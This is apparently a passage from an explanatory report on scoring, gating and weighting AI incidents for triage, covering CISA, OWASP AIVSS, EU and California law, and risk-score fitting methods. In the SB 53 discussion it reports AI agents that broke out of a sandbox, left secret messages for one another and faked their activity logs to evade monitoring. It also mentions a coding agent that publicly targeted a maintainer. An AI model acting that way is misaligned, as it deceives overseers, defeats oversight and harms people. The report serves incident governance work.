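Governments were adding up ordered ratings long before AI incidents needed triage. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rates cyberattacks and other security incidents under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect in April 2017. A federal agency must report an incident within an hour of identifying it, and CISA replies within another hour with a tracking number and a risk rating from the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS).

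The system has eight categories:

- functional impact, or how far services stopped working
- information impact, or what kind of data was lost or damaged
- recoverability
- observed activity, or what the attacker was doing
- the location of that activity in the network
- the type of attacker
- cross-sector dependency, which serves as a weighting factor
- potential impact, meaning the national effect if the victim lost all service

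The reporting agency supplies the first three, and CISA's analysts assess the last three. The result falls into one of several priority levels, from a white "negligible" baseline to a black "emergency", which means an imminent threat to lives, government stability or vital services on a wide scale.

*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the formula as a weighted arithmetic mean that runs from 0 to 100. Each answer has a score, the system multiplies it by the weight of its category, and it adds up the results. In symbols, with s for the answers' scores and w for the weights,

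S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

This is an additive score divided by a constant, so it rests on the same assumptions as a plain sum. The equal-step assumption is weaker here than in the MIT example, because the designers can give each answer any score instead of numbering the answers 1, 2, 3. But they still have to judge how far apart the scores should be, for instance how many points to put between a minimal impact on critical services and a significant impact on non-critical ones, which is listed after it in the options for functional impact.

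A mean also lets low category scores dilute a high one. If all eight categories had equal weights and scores from 0 to 100, an incident with the worst possible functional impact and zeros elsewhere would score 12.5. The real weights may well prevent this, but only if they are very uneven.

The score can also count the same harm twice. CISA's example of an unrecoverable incident is the theft and public posting of sensitive data, and the same theft also raises the score for information impact. Potential impact depends on who the victim is, so a minor intrusion at a large power company can receive points for a disaster that did not occur. That may be sensible for a national agency, which has to prepare for future harm, but the total then combines actual and potential harm.

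The guidelines do not publish the weights. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an official online calculator, includes weights but describes its values as "notional" and different from the government's own. It also recommends that organisations change the options and values to suit their needs. Two organisations that follow this advice could use the same method and still be unable to compare their totals.

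Neither the guidelines nor the demo reports a test of the score against later outcomes or expert decisions. Users therefore have to take the weights on trust and, at least on the published evidence, cannot rely on the pragmatic defence of adding ranks.

Scoring each incident separately also doesn't show whether several incidents belong together. CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* criticises the system for leaving simultaneous, related incidents to expert judgement instead of fixed criteria, which can make the ratings inconsistent. Each of the 20 visa applications is trivial when scored alone, but an agent that repeatedly submits forms to a live government website may be a bigger worry than any single application.

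### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for AI called AIVSS. It scores vulnerabilities in AI agents rather than incidents, so a flaw can get a very high score before anyone has exploited it. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 2026.

An assessor first takes the flaw's CVSS score, from 0 to 10. AIVSS uses version 4.0 of CVSS, which relies on expert judgments rather than simply adding points. Experts scored many groups of similar flaws, and the calculator looks up the score for the flaw's group and lowers it if the flaw is less dangerous than the worst in that group. This method allows for interactions between a flaw's characteristics, because the experts judged each combination as a whole.

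The assessor then marks ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. In version 0.8 they are:

- autonomy
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory that lasts
- changing identity
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

Version 0.5 has almost the same list, but with goal-driven planning in place of control through natural language.

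Adding the marks assumes that the steps between them are equal. For autonomy, an agent gets 0 if a human approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only in non-critical settings or a closed-off test space, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems. Moving from human approval of every action to acting alone in a test space therefore adds 0.5, the same as moving from the test space to acting alone in a city's water plant.

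The two versions combine the sum with the CVSS score in different ways. In version 0.5, OWASP averages them and multiplies the result by a threat multiplier, which reflects whether attackers are known to be using the flaw:

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

Its stated reason is that the flaw and the agent's features matter equally, and that an average is simple and stays between 0 and 10. In version 0.8, the agent's features instead add a share of the headroom, which is the distance between the CVSS score and 10:

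AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The reasoning is that an agent's abilities can only make a flaw worse. A flaw that exposes a database is bad in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor.

One of OWASP's examples for version 0.5 concerns attackers who infect an agent that coordinates other agents. It has a CVSS score of 8.3, a factor sum of 6.5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, which is the default and means that a working exploit exists. With no discount for mitigation, the two formulas give:

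| Version | Calculation | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.18 | 7.2 | High |
| 0.8 | 8.3 + (1.7 × 0.65 × 0.97) = 9.37 | 9.4 | Critical |

The flaw and the agent are unchanged, and the comparison keeps the factor sum at 6.5 to isolate the effect of the formula. An assessor using version 0.8 might get a different sum, though, because the list of factors changed. OWASP's own version 0.8 example for the same type of risk has a CVSS score of 9.4 and a factor sum of 9.5, which together give a score of 10.0.

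The two formulas also weight the factor sum differently. In version 0.5, one more point on the factor sum always adds 0.49 to the result. In version 0.8, the factor sum interacts with the CVSS score, so one more point adds 0.77 if the CVSS score is 2.1 but only 0.06 if it is 9.4.

Averaging can give a severe flaw too low a score. In one example from version 0.5, a corrupted software library gives an attacker complete control of the computer an agent runs on. The flaw's CVSS score is 9.3, but the agent's features hardly matter to the attack, so the factor sum is 1.0 and the final score is 5.0, or Medium. A complete takeover is just as serious when the agent is simple. Version 0.8 fixes this by keeping the final score at or above the CVSS score unless a mitigation discount applies.

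But the new version makes it harder to tell risks apart, which limits its use for triage. Under version 0.5, none of OWASP's ten example risks is Critical, four are High, five are Medium and one is Low. Under version 0.8, seven are Critical and three are High. Part of this shift comes from the new formula, and part from OWASP changing many of the marks. For example, an attack that gradually shifts an assistant's goals rose from 3.0 to 7.1, although its CVSS score stayed at 2.1. The new formula with the old marks would have given 5.2, and the new marks account for the rest of the increase.

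In the version 0.8 examples, OWASP also counts some things repeatedly. One example concerns an agent whose logs are missing or wrong. The CVSS score of 5.3 already reflects the damage to the logs, but OWASP also gives the agent marks on eight of the ten features and explains each by the logging failure: the agent acts without logging, uses tools without logging, can't be traced, and so on. The factor sum of 6.5 raises the score to 8.3, from Medium to High. OWASP gives opacity the full mark in all ten examples, so that feature doesn't help rank them by severity.

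In version 0.8, OWASP warns that the scores "are not interval data" and tells users not to average them across findings and to go by the severity band instead of the decimals. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different because 6.8 is Medium and 7.2 is High.

The warning against averaging is right, but it covers only the scores of different flaws. To score each flaw, the method still adds up ten ordinal marks and combines the sum with another score. It's also hard to see why a difference of 0.4 should matter at a boundary if a difference of 1.9, from 7.0 to 8.9, means nothing within a band. Bands need cut-offs, but a flaw just above one is probably much like a flaw just below it.

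The mitigation factor is the least settled part. It is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. The infected coordinator's score of 9.4 would fall to 7.8 with partial safeguards and to 6.3 with strong ones. OWASP says that the floor of 0.67 is "a provisional anchor" agreed among the designers, which it intends to adjust as organisations report how well their safeguards work. For now, a flaw with strong safeguards can't score above 6.7, which is rated Medium, however dangerous the agent. With a floor of 0.70, the worst such flaws would score 7.0 and be rated High.

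## Rules that override or replace the sum

In the example, the hospital death scores 2 points and the Hugging Face break-in scores 3. Giving item D more points would reverse that order, but an organisation could also change the scoring rule. It could use only each incident's worst rating, let a single answer determine the response, or replace the arithmetic with a decision tree.

### The highest category

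Suppose two incidents have ratings from 1 to 5 in 13 categories of harm, as on the MIT tracker's scale.

| Incident | Ratings | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | One 5, twelve 1s | 17 | 5 |
| Q | Four 3s, nine 1s | 21 | 3 |

Q ranks first by sum, and P ranks first by highest rating. In the forecasting study, a 5 for physical harm means more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence, so P is plainly worse if its 5 is in that category. Q still has the higher sum because it is two steps above the lowest level in each of four categories, eight in total, while P is four steps above it in one.

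In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) measured how dangerous a language model's answers to patients could be. Three other models rated each answer from 0 to 5 in six categories of risky language. For example, "stop your insulin" gets a 5 as an instruction about treatment. Doshi used an answer's highest rating in any category as its overall risk instead of adding the ratings, arguing that severity is "ordinal, not additive".

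The highest rating does have the advantage of ranking P first under any labels that keep the levels in order. The sum's ranking depends on the labels used: with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, P's sum would be 28 and Q's 25, so the sum would now rank P first. Doshi doesn't apply the principle consistently, though, because the framework averages the three judges' ratings in each category, and averaging assumes equal steps.

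Taking the highest rating still requires deciding how ratings in different categories compare. By the forecasting study's definitions, a data breach affecting over a million people gets a 4 for privacy, and an accident that kills 99 people gets a 3 for physical harm. The breach would rank above the accident, which few people would accept.

Using the highest rating also produces many ties. Thirteen ratings from 1 to 5 can add up to 53 different totals, but the highest rating can take only five values. With yes/no items, the rule only separates incidents with at least one yes from those with none. The break-in and the visa applications each have at least one yes, so they would tie if the rule were applied to the example score.

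One mistaken rating can also decide the result. If a rater wrongly gives a 5 in 2% of categories, and the mistakes are independent, about 23% of incidents rated on 13 categories will have at least one false 5. Doshi found that the judges agreed poorly in two of the six categories (0.19 and 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet a high rating in either can set the overall risk. The framework also reports how many categories apply to each answer, because several risks may compound.

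### Gates and decision trees

A gate is a condition that settles an incident's class regardless of its total score. For example, medical staff start helping a baby that isn't breathing before anyone has worked out the Apgar score. Gomez and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Some gates instead remove an incident from the queue, such as a rule that discards reports in which AI played no part.

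A decision tree consists of questions whose answers lead to a response. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed for software flaws, is a well-known example. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

- Are attackers using the flaw already, has somebody only demonstrated how to, or neither?
- Could attackers automate the attack?
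- Would it give them partial or total control of the affected software?
- Would the harm to the organisation's mission and to the public be low, medium or high?

Each of the 36 combinations of answers leads to one of four responses, from "Track" (fix the flaw in the normal update cycle) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible, with senior managers involved). For example, the response is "Act" if attackers are already using the flaw, can automate the attack and can take total control, and the potential harm is high.

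A tree can handle interactions that a plain sum misses, because the designers choose a response for each combination. But choosing 36 responses takes at least as much judgement as choosing four weights. A full tree for 13 categories rated 1 to 5 would need about 1.2 billion paths, so a usable tree has to skip most questions on most branches.

### A flowchart tried on ten incidents

The rules that Gomez and colleagues tested form a flowchart with eight criteria:

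1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the incident fall within the scheme's scope?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, unrelated to the weights in a score), or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
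5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 or 5?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A yes to the third question escalates the incident at once, even without confirmed harm. Otherwise, escalation generally requires harm at level 4 or above that crosses borders. Less serious incidents may lead to an alert, in which countries share information or offer help. The flowchart discards the rest.

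Gomez and colleagues picked the ten incidents to cover four areas that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as high-risk: weapons of the kinds in question 3, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They added newer problems, such as poisoned training data. Because they chose the sample for variety, it can reveal weak points in the flowchart but not how often the flowchart would be wrong in ordinary use.

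| Verdict | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Hacking by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code; the sexualised Grok images; psychological harm among chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; websites that planted Russian disinformation in training data |
| Alert (2) | The exposed Moltbook database; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
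| Discard (3) | The alleged ricin plot; the reported use of AI to identify military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities before a school shooting |

All three discarded cases involve people who died or could have died. The military case was out of scope because the flowchart follows exclusions in existing law. The ricin plot is more worrying for triage because AI's part in it was unconfirmed, as it often will be on the day a report arrives. A gate that treats "not confirmed" as "no" will discard some of the incidents that most need checking.

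Like incident Q, the Grok images and the psychological harm had several 3s and no 4, and the flowchart had no way to combine the categories. Both still ended up as "escalate". Gomez and colleagues explain that question 4 grouped the many small events and that the groups then passed the severity test. But neither case reaches level 4 under the scale's definitions, so both verdicts seem to rest on the assessors' own view of the combined harm.

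The Moltbook exposure shows the value of a gate for near misses. The actual harm was at level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues estimated that it would have reached 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited the database. Question 8 triggered an alert. Without it, an assessor looking only at the actual harm would have had little reason to act.

Gates also work poorly for continuous harm. If chatbot users around the world suffer psychological harm every week, the answer to the questions about spread is always yes, so the gate is always open and can't help sort incidents. Gomez and colleagues propose opening the gate only when harm rises abnormally above a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. They acknowledge that this would require common definitions, as well as data that mostly only the AI companies hold.

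The designers applied the flowchart themselves and also judged whether its verdicts were correct. No independent panel decided what verdict each incident deserved. The designers accept that other assessors might have answered some questions differently.

### Gates in law

Laws on incident reporting mostly use gates, because a company needs to know whether it has a duty to report. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

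- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, any one of the listed harms is enough to make an incident serious, and no amount of lesser harm can substitute for one. Article 73 normally gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report, but ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, carries this schedule and its fines over into a new Article 75(1a).

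*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition requires harm that has already happened, though Gomez and colleagues regard breaches of fundamental rights as a partial exception. Applying the definition also takes much judgement. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious" harm to health, and that companies can't test for a breach until someone works out which EU obligations count as protecting fundamental rights.

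California's SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
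- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, but a single injury is enough for the first and third triggers. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

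Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local). A spokesperson for the office added that the state's AI safety law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable" (Pho, 2026).

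The break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion, so the first three triggers clearly don't apply. The fourth is less clear. According to Mission Local, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception to get around monitoring. The law makes an exception only for evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the exception expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its exercises to measure hacking. The remaining condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is also open to argument. Deciding whether a yes-or-no gate applies can therefore take as much judgement as choosing a rating.

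OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI, but that doesn't establish that EU law required it to. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The governor announced the state's own recommendations on 18 November, which include wider incident reporting but are not yet law (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). New York has adopted California's definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, so the same doubts will arise there.

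The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at banks and other financial firms, combines a gate with a count. Under the detailed rules, an incident can be "major" only if it affects a critical service. It must also involve a malicious break-in that may lead to data loss, or meet at least two other thresholds. Gomez and colleagues list several of these thresholds:

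- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- two or more EU countries affected
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

Suppose a bank's AI fraud filter wrongly blocks payments for 30 hours. The failure affects 3% of clients, all in one country, and costs €150,000. The incident is major because it affects a critical service and passes the thresholds for duration and cost. If it had cost €90,000 and passed only the duration threshold, it would not have been major.

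Counting the thresholds an incident meets lets moderate harms add up, and DORA's thresholds are low enough to catch them. Its financial threshold is roughly ten thousand times lower than the $1 billion in California's SB 53. But each threshold counts the same however far an incident exceeds it, so an incident that caused a €50 million loss but met no other threshold would not qualify. DORA also requires firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause, which SB 53 does not. A similar rule for AI incidents would make a reviewer consider the 20 visa applications together.

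### A gate and a sum together

The hospital death shows why gates are useful. With a gate for deaths, no combination of lesser items can outscore a death, and the rater can stop as soon as they establish that someone died.

The break-in supports using sums. It lacked the kind of extreme fact that California's law mostly relies on, but the facts behind its three points together justify an urgent response. The example score assigns it that response, although two of the three points are disputable.

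A hybrid rule can handle both incidents. On the 13-category scale, for instance, an incident could get a same-day review if any category reaches 5 or at least four categories reach 3. P qualifies under the first condition and Q under the second. Because the rule counts categories instead of adding levels, the steps between levels don't have to be equal, but a 3 in one category still has to be comparable to a 3 in another.

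The simplest hybrid for the example score makes item D a gate. If someone died or was seriously injured, the incident gets a same-day review. Otherwise the total is A + B + C, and the bands stay the same. The table adds an invented case in which a warehouse robot breaks a worker's leg, which later heals completely.

| Incident | Old total | Old response | Item D | A + B + C | New response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
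| Hospital death | 2 | Within the week | Yes | 1 | Same day |
| Broken leg | 1 | Routine | Yes | 0 | Same day |
| Hugging Face break-in | 3 | Same day | No | 3 | Same day |
| Visa applications | 1 | Routine | No | 1 | Routine |

The gate raises the response for four of the 16 possible sets of answers, those in which item D applies with at most one other item. It leaves the response for the other 12 unchanged.

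Giving item D three points and keeping the old bands would produce the same responses, but the gate still works if the scoring later changes. For example, if the organisation raised the same-day cut-off to 4, the gate would still guarantee a same-day review for an injury, while three points would not.

A gate also makes a mistake on item D more consequential. Under the old rule, a false report of an injury with no other yes answers added one point and stayed in routine handling, but under the new rule it triggers a same-day review. The extra work is still reasonable for a case like the anonymous hospital message, where checking might take an hour and someone could die during a delay. The gate should therefore open on a credible allegation, without waiting for proof, and the reviewer can lower the priority if the allegation turns out to be false.

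The new gate does not settle the doubts about the break-in, which could still score anywhere from 1 to 3. A second gate for loss of developer control, like the one in Gomez and colleagues' third question, would probably send it to the top without a count of the affected organisations. But adding a gate for every alarming kind of incident would soon fill the queue. If each of five gates opened for 4% of incidents, independently of the others, about 18% of incidents would get a same-day review whatever their totals. A team that could review only 10% that quickly would need another rule to choose among them.

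## How weights are chosen and turned into points

A gate handles incidents involving death or serious injury but does not rank the rest, and for those the example score still gives every item one point. A designer who wants better weights can ask experts, estimate the weights from past incidents with a statistical model, or use a computer to search for the whole-number weights that best fit past incidents. The example below has no gate, so item D needs a weight too.

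### Asking experts

In the simplest case, a panel agrees on the points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. The experts who designed it gave one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

Larger panels often use the Delphi method. Each expert answers a questionnaire separately, sees a summary of everyone's answers and then answers again. This repeats until the experts agree or their answers stop changing. The method keeps the most senior person from deciding the result.

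The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which intensive care doctors use worldwide, shows how an expert panel can be combined with data. It came out of a consensus meeting in 1994, and according to *The SOFA score*, its designers wanted to describe organ failure, not to predict who would die. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. Every system has the same maximum, so the experts' weighting is in the cut-offs, which set how severe a problem must be to earn each point. For example, in the 2025 revision, the third point for blood clotting requires a platelet count of 80,000 per microlitre or less, and the fourth requires 50,000 or less.

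*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the revision, in which sixty experts went through Delphi rounds and drafted scores for eight organ systems. The team then checked the draft against data from 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. They used statistical models to find the cut-offs that best separated patients by risk of death, and the results broadly supported the experts' choices. The experts dropped the proposed gut score because it had no association with death among 406,469 Austrian patients. They also dropped an immune score that they decided did not capture immune failure properly.

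The experts still made the final decisions. If the data conflicted with their judgement, the project's rules put content validity (whether the score covers what doctors mean by organ failure) ahead of predicting death. The revision predicts death about as well as the original. Its c-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived, is 0.79, up from 0.77, and the margins of error overlap. Ranzani and colleagues say better prediction was not necessarily the aim.

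Experts may struggle to say how many points a broken limit deserves, but find it easier to say which of two incidents they would open first. In a paired comparison, each expert makes this choice for many pairs of incidents, and a statistical model finds the weights that best reproduce the choices. For the example score, comparing incidents item by item settles more than half of the pairs of answer sets and leaves 55. An answer that both incidents share adds the same points to both totals, so those 55 pairs reduce to 25 distinct questions, such as whether an incident with only item D should come before one with A, B and C. Asking about some of the other 30 pairs too would test whether a sum is suitable at all. If an expert puts C ahead of B when neither incident has item A, but B ahead of C when both do, no set of weights can reproduce those answers.

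### Weights for autonomous-vehicle incidents

Even good weights can't correct bad ratings. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) weighted 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database by severity to calculate monthly totals. They adapted the weights from KABCO, a US scale for road crashes that runs from K (someone died) to O (only property damage).

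| Severity | Weight | Incidents | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **75** | **180** |

Abraham and colleagues justify the weights only by assuming that worse incidents deserve proportionally more attention. That doesn't explain why a severe incident should count as much as 50 negligible ones instead of 20 or 500. The highest weight made no difference, because none of the 75 incidents was rated severe. The incidents include at least two well-known fatal crashes, one involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and one involving an Uber test car in 2018. Neither crash was even rated substantial, although allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software were rated substantial. The ratings came from a database field that covers national security impact, not physical harm.

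If the two fatal crashes had counted as severe, the total would have risen from 180 to about 276, and those two incidents would have made up more than a third of it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for validated severity scales. They also found that the weighted total was rising slightly while the number of incidents was flat, and suggest that incidents may be getting more serious. The trend was not statistically significant, and the ratings are poor evidence for it because they did not count the two fatal crashes as severe.

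### Estimating weights with logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates weights from past cases with known outcomes. For the example score, each case is an old incident with its four answers and the panel's verdict on whether it was an emergency.

The method uses odds instead of probabilities. If 10 of 100 incidents are emergencies, the probability is 10% and the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. It then takes the natural logarithm of the odds, which can be any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The model is a sum:

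ln(odds of an emergency) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃C + b₄D

The intercept, b₀, sets the risk when every answer is no. Each other b is a coefficient, the amount the log-odds rise when one answer changes from no to yes and the others stay the same. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the panel's actual verdicts as likely as possible.

As an invented example, suppose the coefficients are 0.4, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9. To turn them into points, the designer divides each by the smallest and rounds to the nearest whole number.

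| Item | Coefficient | Yes multiplies the odds by | Coefficient ÷ 0.4 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. More than one organisation | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B. Against an instruction or limit | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| C. Damage not fully undoable | 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.25 | 3 |
| D. Death or serious injury | 1.9 | 6.7 | 4.75 | 5 |

If an incident has a 10% chance of being an emergency, learning that someone was seriously injured raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.74, which is a 43% chance.

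With these points, the total runs from 0 to 11. The hospital death scores 8, the Hugging Face break-in 6, the worker's broken leg 5 and the visa applications 2. Even without a gate, the death now ranks above the break-in. But disputed answers also matter more now. The break-in could score from 2 to 6, because raters can reasonably answer item C either way and it is worth three points.

### What rounding loses

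The original coefficients give each of the 16 sets of answers a different sum, but the points give only 12 different totals. An incident with only item D and one with only items B and C both score 5 points, although their coefficients add up to 1.9 and 2.1. If the first has a 40% chance of being an emergency, the second has a 45% chance. Rounding creates four such ties but doesn't reverse the order of any two answer sets, so it does little harm here.

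Dividing by the smallest coefficient is a bigger worry because all the points then depend on one number, which may be little more than noise. If the estimate for item A had been 0.5 instead of 0.4, and nothing about death or disobedience had changed, the points would be 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it had been 0.1, they would be 1, 8, 13 and 19.

Medical researchers still use this method. In *Predicting postpartum diastasis recti abdominis using early-pregnancy abdominal wall ultrasound radiomics*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a score for the risk that a woman's abdominal muscles stay separated after birth. Their coefficients were 0.512 and 0.209 for two scores derived from ultrasound images, 0.188 for body mass index (BMI) and −0.185 for regular exercise. Exercise lowers the risk, so they gave the point for not exercising regularly. Dividing the coefficients by 0.185, ignoring the minus sign,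 gives 2.8, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, which round to 3, 1, 1 and 1.

The BMI item shows a weakness of the method. Its coefficient of 0.188 appears to be the effect of one extra unit of BMI, but the score gives a single point to everyone with a BMI of 24 or more. If so, a BMI five units higher adds 0.94 to a woman's log-odds in the model, which would be worth about five points.

### The Framingham points method

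Lisa Sullivan and colleagues published a method in 2004 that handles measurements like BMI better. They developed it for the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a town in Massachusetts since 1948. It differs from simple division in two ways. The designer splits each measurement into ranges and picks a typical value for each, usually the midpoint. The designer also chooses what one point should mean, instead of leaving that to the smallest coefficient. In the Framingham heart scores, one point typically stands for the extra risk that comes with being five years older. The points for a range are then

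points = coefficient × (typical value of the range − typical value of the lowest-risk range) ÷ value of one point

and the designer rounds the result. A table then gives the risk for each total.

Suppose the example score gained a fifth item, the number of days before anyone noticed the incident, with an invented coefficient of 0.04 per day. The designer could let one point stand for ten days' delay, which adds 0.4 to the unrounded score. A delay of 0 to 9 days then adds no points, 10 to 19 days adds one, and 20 to 29 days adds two. The other items keep their 1, 2, 3 and 5 points. If the designer instead divided every coefficient by the smallest one, 0.04, one point would stand for a single day, and item A would get 10 points and item D about 48.

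The Framingham method still rounds each coefficient separately, and grouping values into ranges loses some detail. For example, incidents noticed after 10 days and after 19 days both get one point, while an incident noticed after 20 days gets two.

### Searching for whole numbers directly

Rounding finds good coefficients first and damages them afterwards. RiskSLIM, the method that Ustun and Rudin developed, considers only whole-number weights from the start, for example from −5 to 5. It minimises

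average logistic loss + penalty × number of items used

The logistic loss measures how far a prediction was from what happened. If a score gives an incident an 80% chance of being an emergency, the loss is 0.22 if it is one and 1.61 if it isn't. The penalty removes items that hardly improve the fit. To avoid trying every combination, the algorithm approximates the curved loss with straight lines and rules out groups of weights that can't beat the best set found so far. If it finishes, it proves that no other permitted weights do better on those data.

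The designer can also add conditions on the weights. For the example score, the designer might require item D to outweigh A, B and C together, and then measure how much worse the score fits past cases. Whoever has to decide can then see how much fit they would lose by imposing that moral principle.

FasterRisk, by Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, gives up the proof of optimality in exchange for speed and flexibility. In RiskSLIM, one point always stands for one unit of log-odds. Coefficients of 0.4, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9 would therefore end up near 0, 1, 1 and 2, and item A would probably disappear. FasterRisk adds a multiplier, m, so that a point can be worth less:

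risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(total + intercept) ÷ m))

With a multiplier m of 2.5, one point equals 0.4 on the original coefficient scale, and the weights can be 1, 2, 3 and 5. FasterRisk first finds several good sets of unrounded coefficients. It then tries about 20 multipliers on each set and rounds the coefficients one at a time, taking the effect of the others into account at each step.

Liu and colleagues show the problem with plain rounding using a model whose coefficients are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. These round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest item gets the same single point as one with little over half its effect, and three items drop out. They tested their own method, FasterRisk, on six public datasets, with questions such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. It ranked cases better than both RiskSLIM and several rounding methods, and it was much faster. On most of the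 datasets, RiskSLIM ran out of time after 15 minutes once the score had more than a few items, and giving it an hour did not close the gap with FasterRisk. Although Liu and colleagues were evaluating their own method, they compared it with rivals that included the best one available. Ustun and Rudin also report that RiskSLIM did better than rounding, and warn that scaling and rounding can distort the predicted risks in ways that are hard to fix.

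Four yes/no items don't need such algorithms. With weights from 0 to 5, there are only 1,296 possible sets, and a laptop can try them all. Different scores may also perform almost equally well. On a dataset of 961 breast lumps, FasterRisk found two scores that shared four items. The fifth was the shape of the lump in one score and an age of 45 or more in the other. Their c-statistics on new cases were 0.853 and 0.859. A few dozen AI incidents certainly won't be enough to settle which items belong in a score when hundreds of patients weren't.

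### How many incidents it takes

Any method that fits weights to data also fits chance patterns in that data, which is called overfitting. If three of the four past incidents that affected several organisations happened to be emergencies, item A gets a high weight even if it has no real link to emergencies. An overfitted score performs better on the incidents used to build it than on new ones, and it overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones.

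The usual remedy is shrinkage, in which the analyst multiplies all the coefficients by a factor below 1, such as 0.9, to pull the predictions towards the average. The example's coefficients become 0.36, 0.72, 1.17 and 1.71, which still convert to 1, 2, 3 and 5 points, so only the risk attached to each total changes. Shrinking them all by the same factor therefore can't correct a weight that is wrong relative to the others. Other forms of shrinkage reduce weak coefficients more than strong ones and can change the points, but they also need data.

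Small samples can also leave the method unable to produce a finite coefficient. Suppose the past incidents include six with a death or serious injury, and the panel called all six emergencies. Raising the coefficient for item D then always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. A gate avoids this problem because it doesn't need an estimated coefficient.

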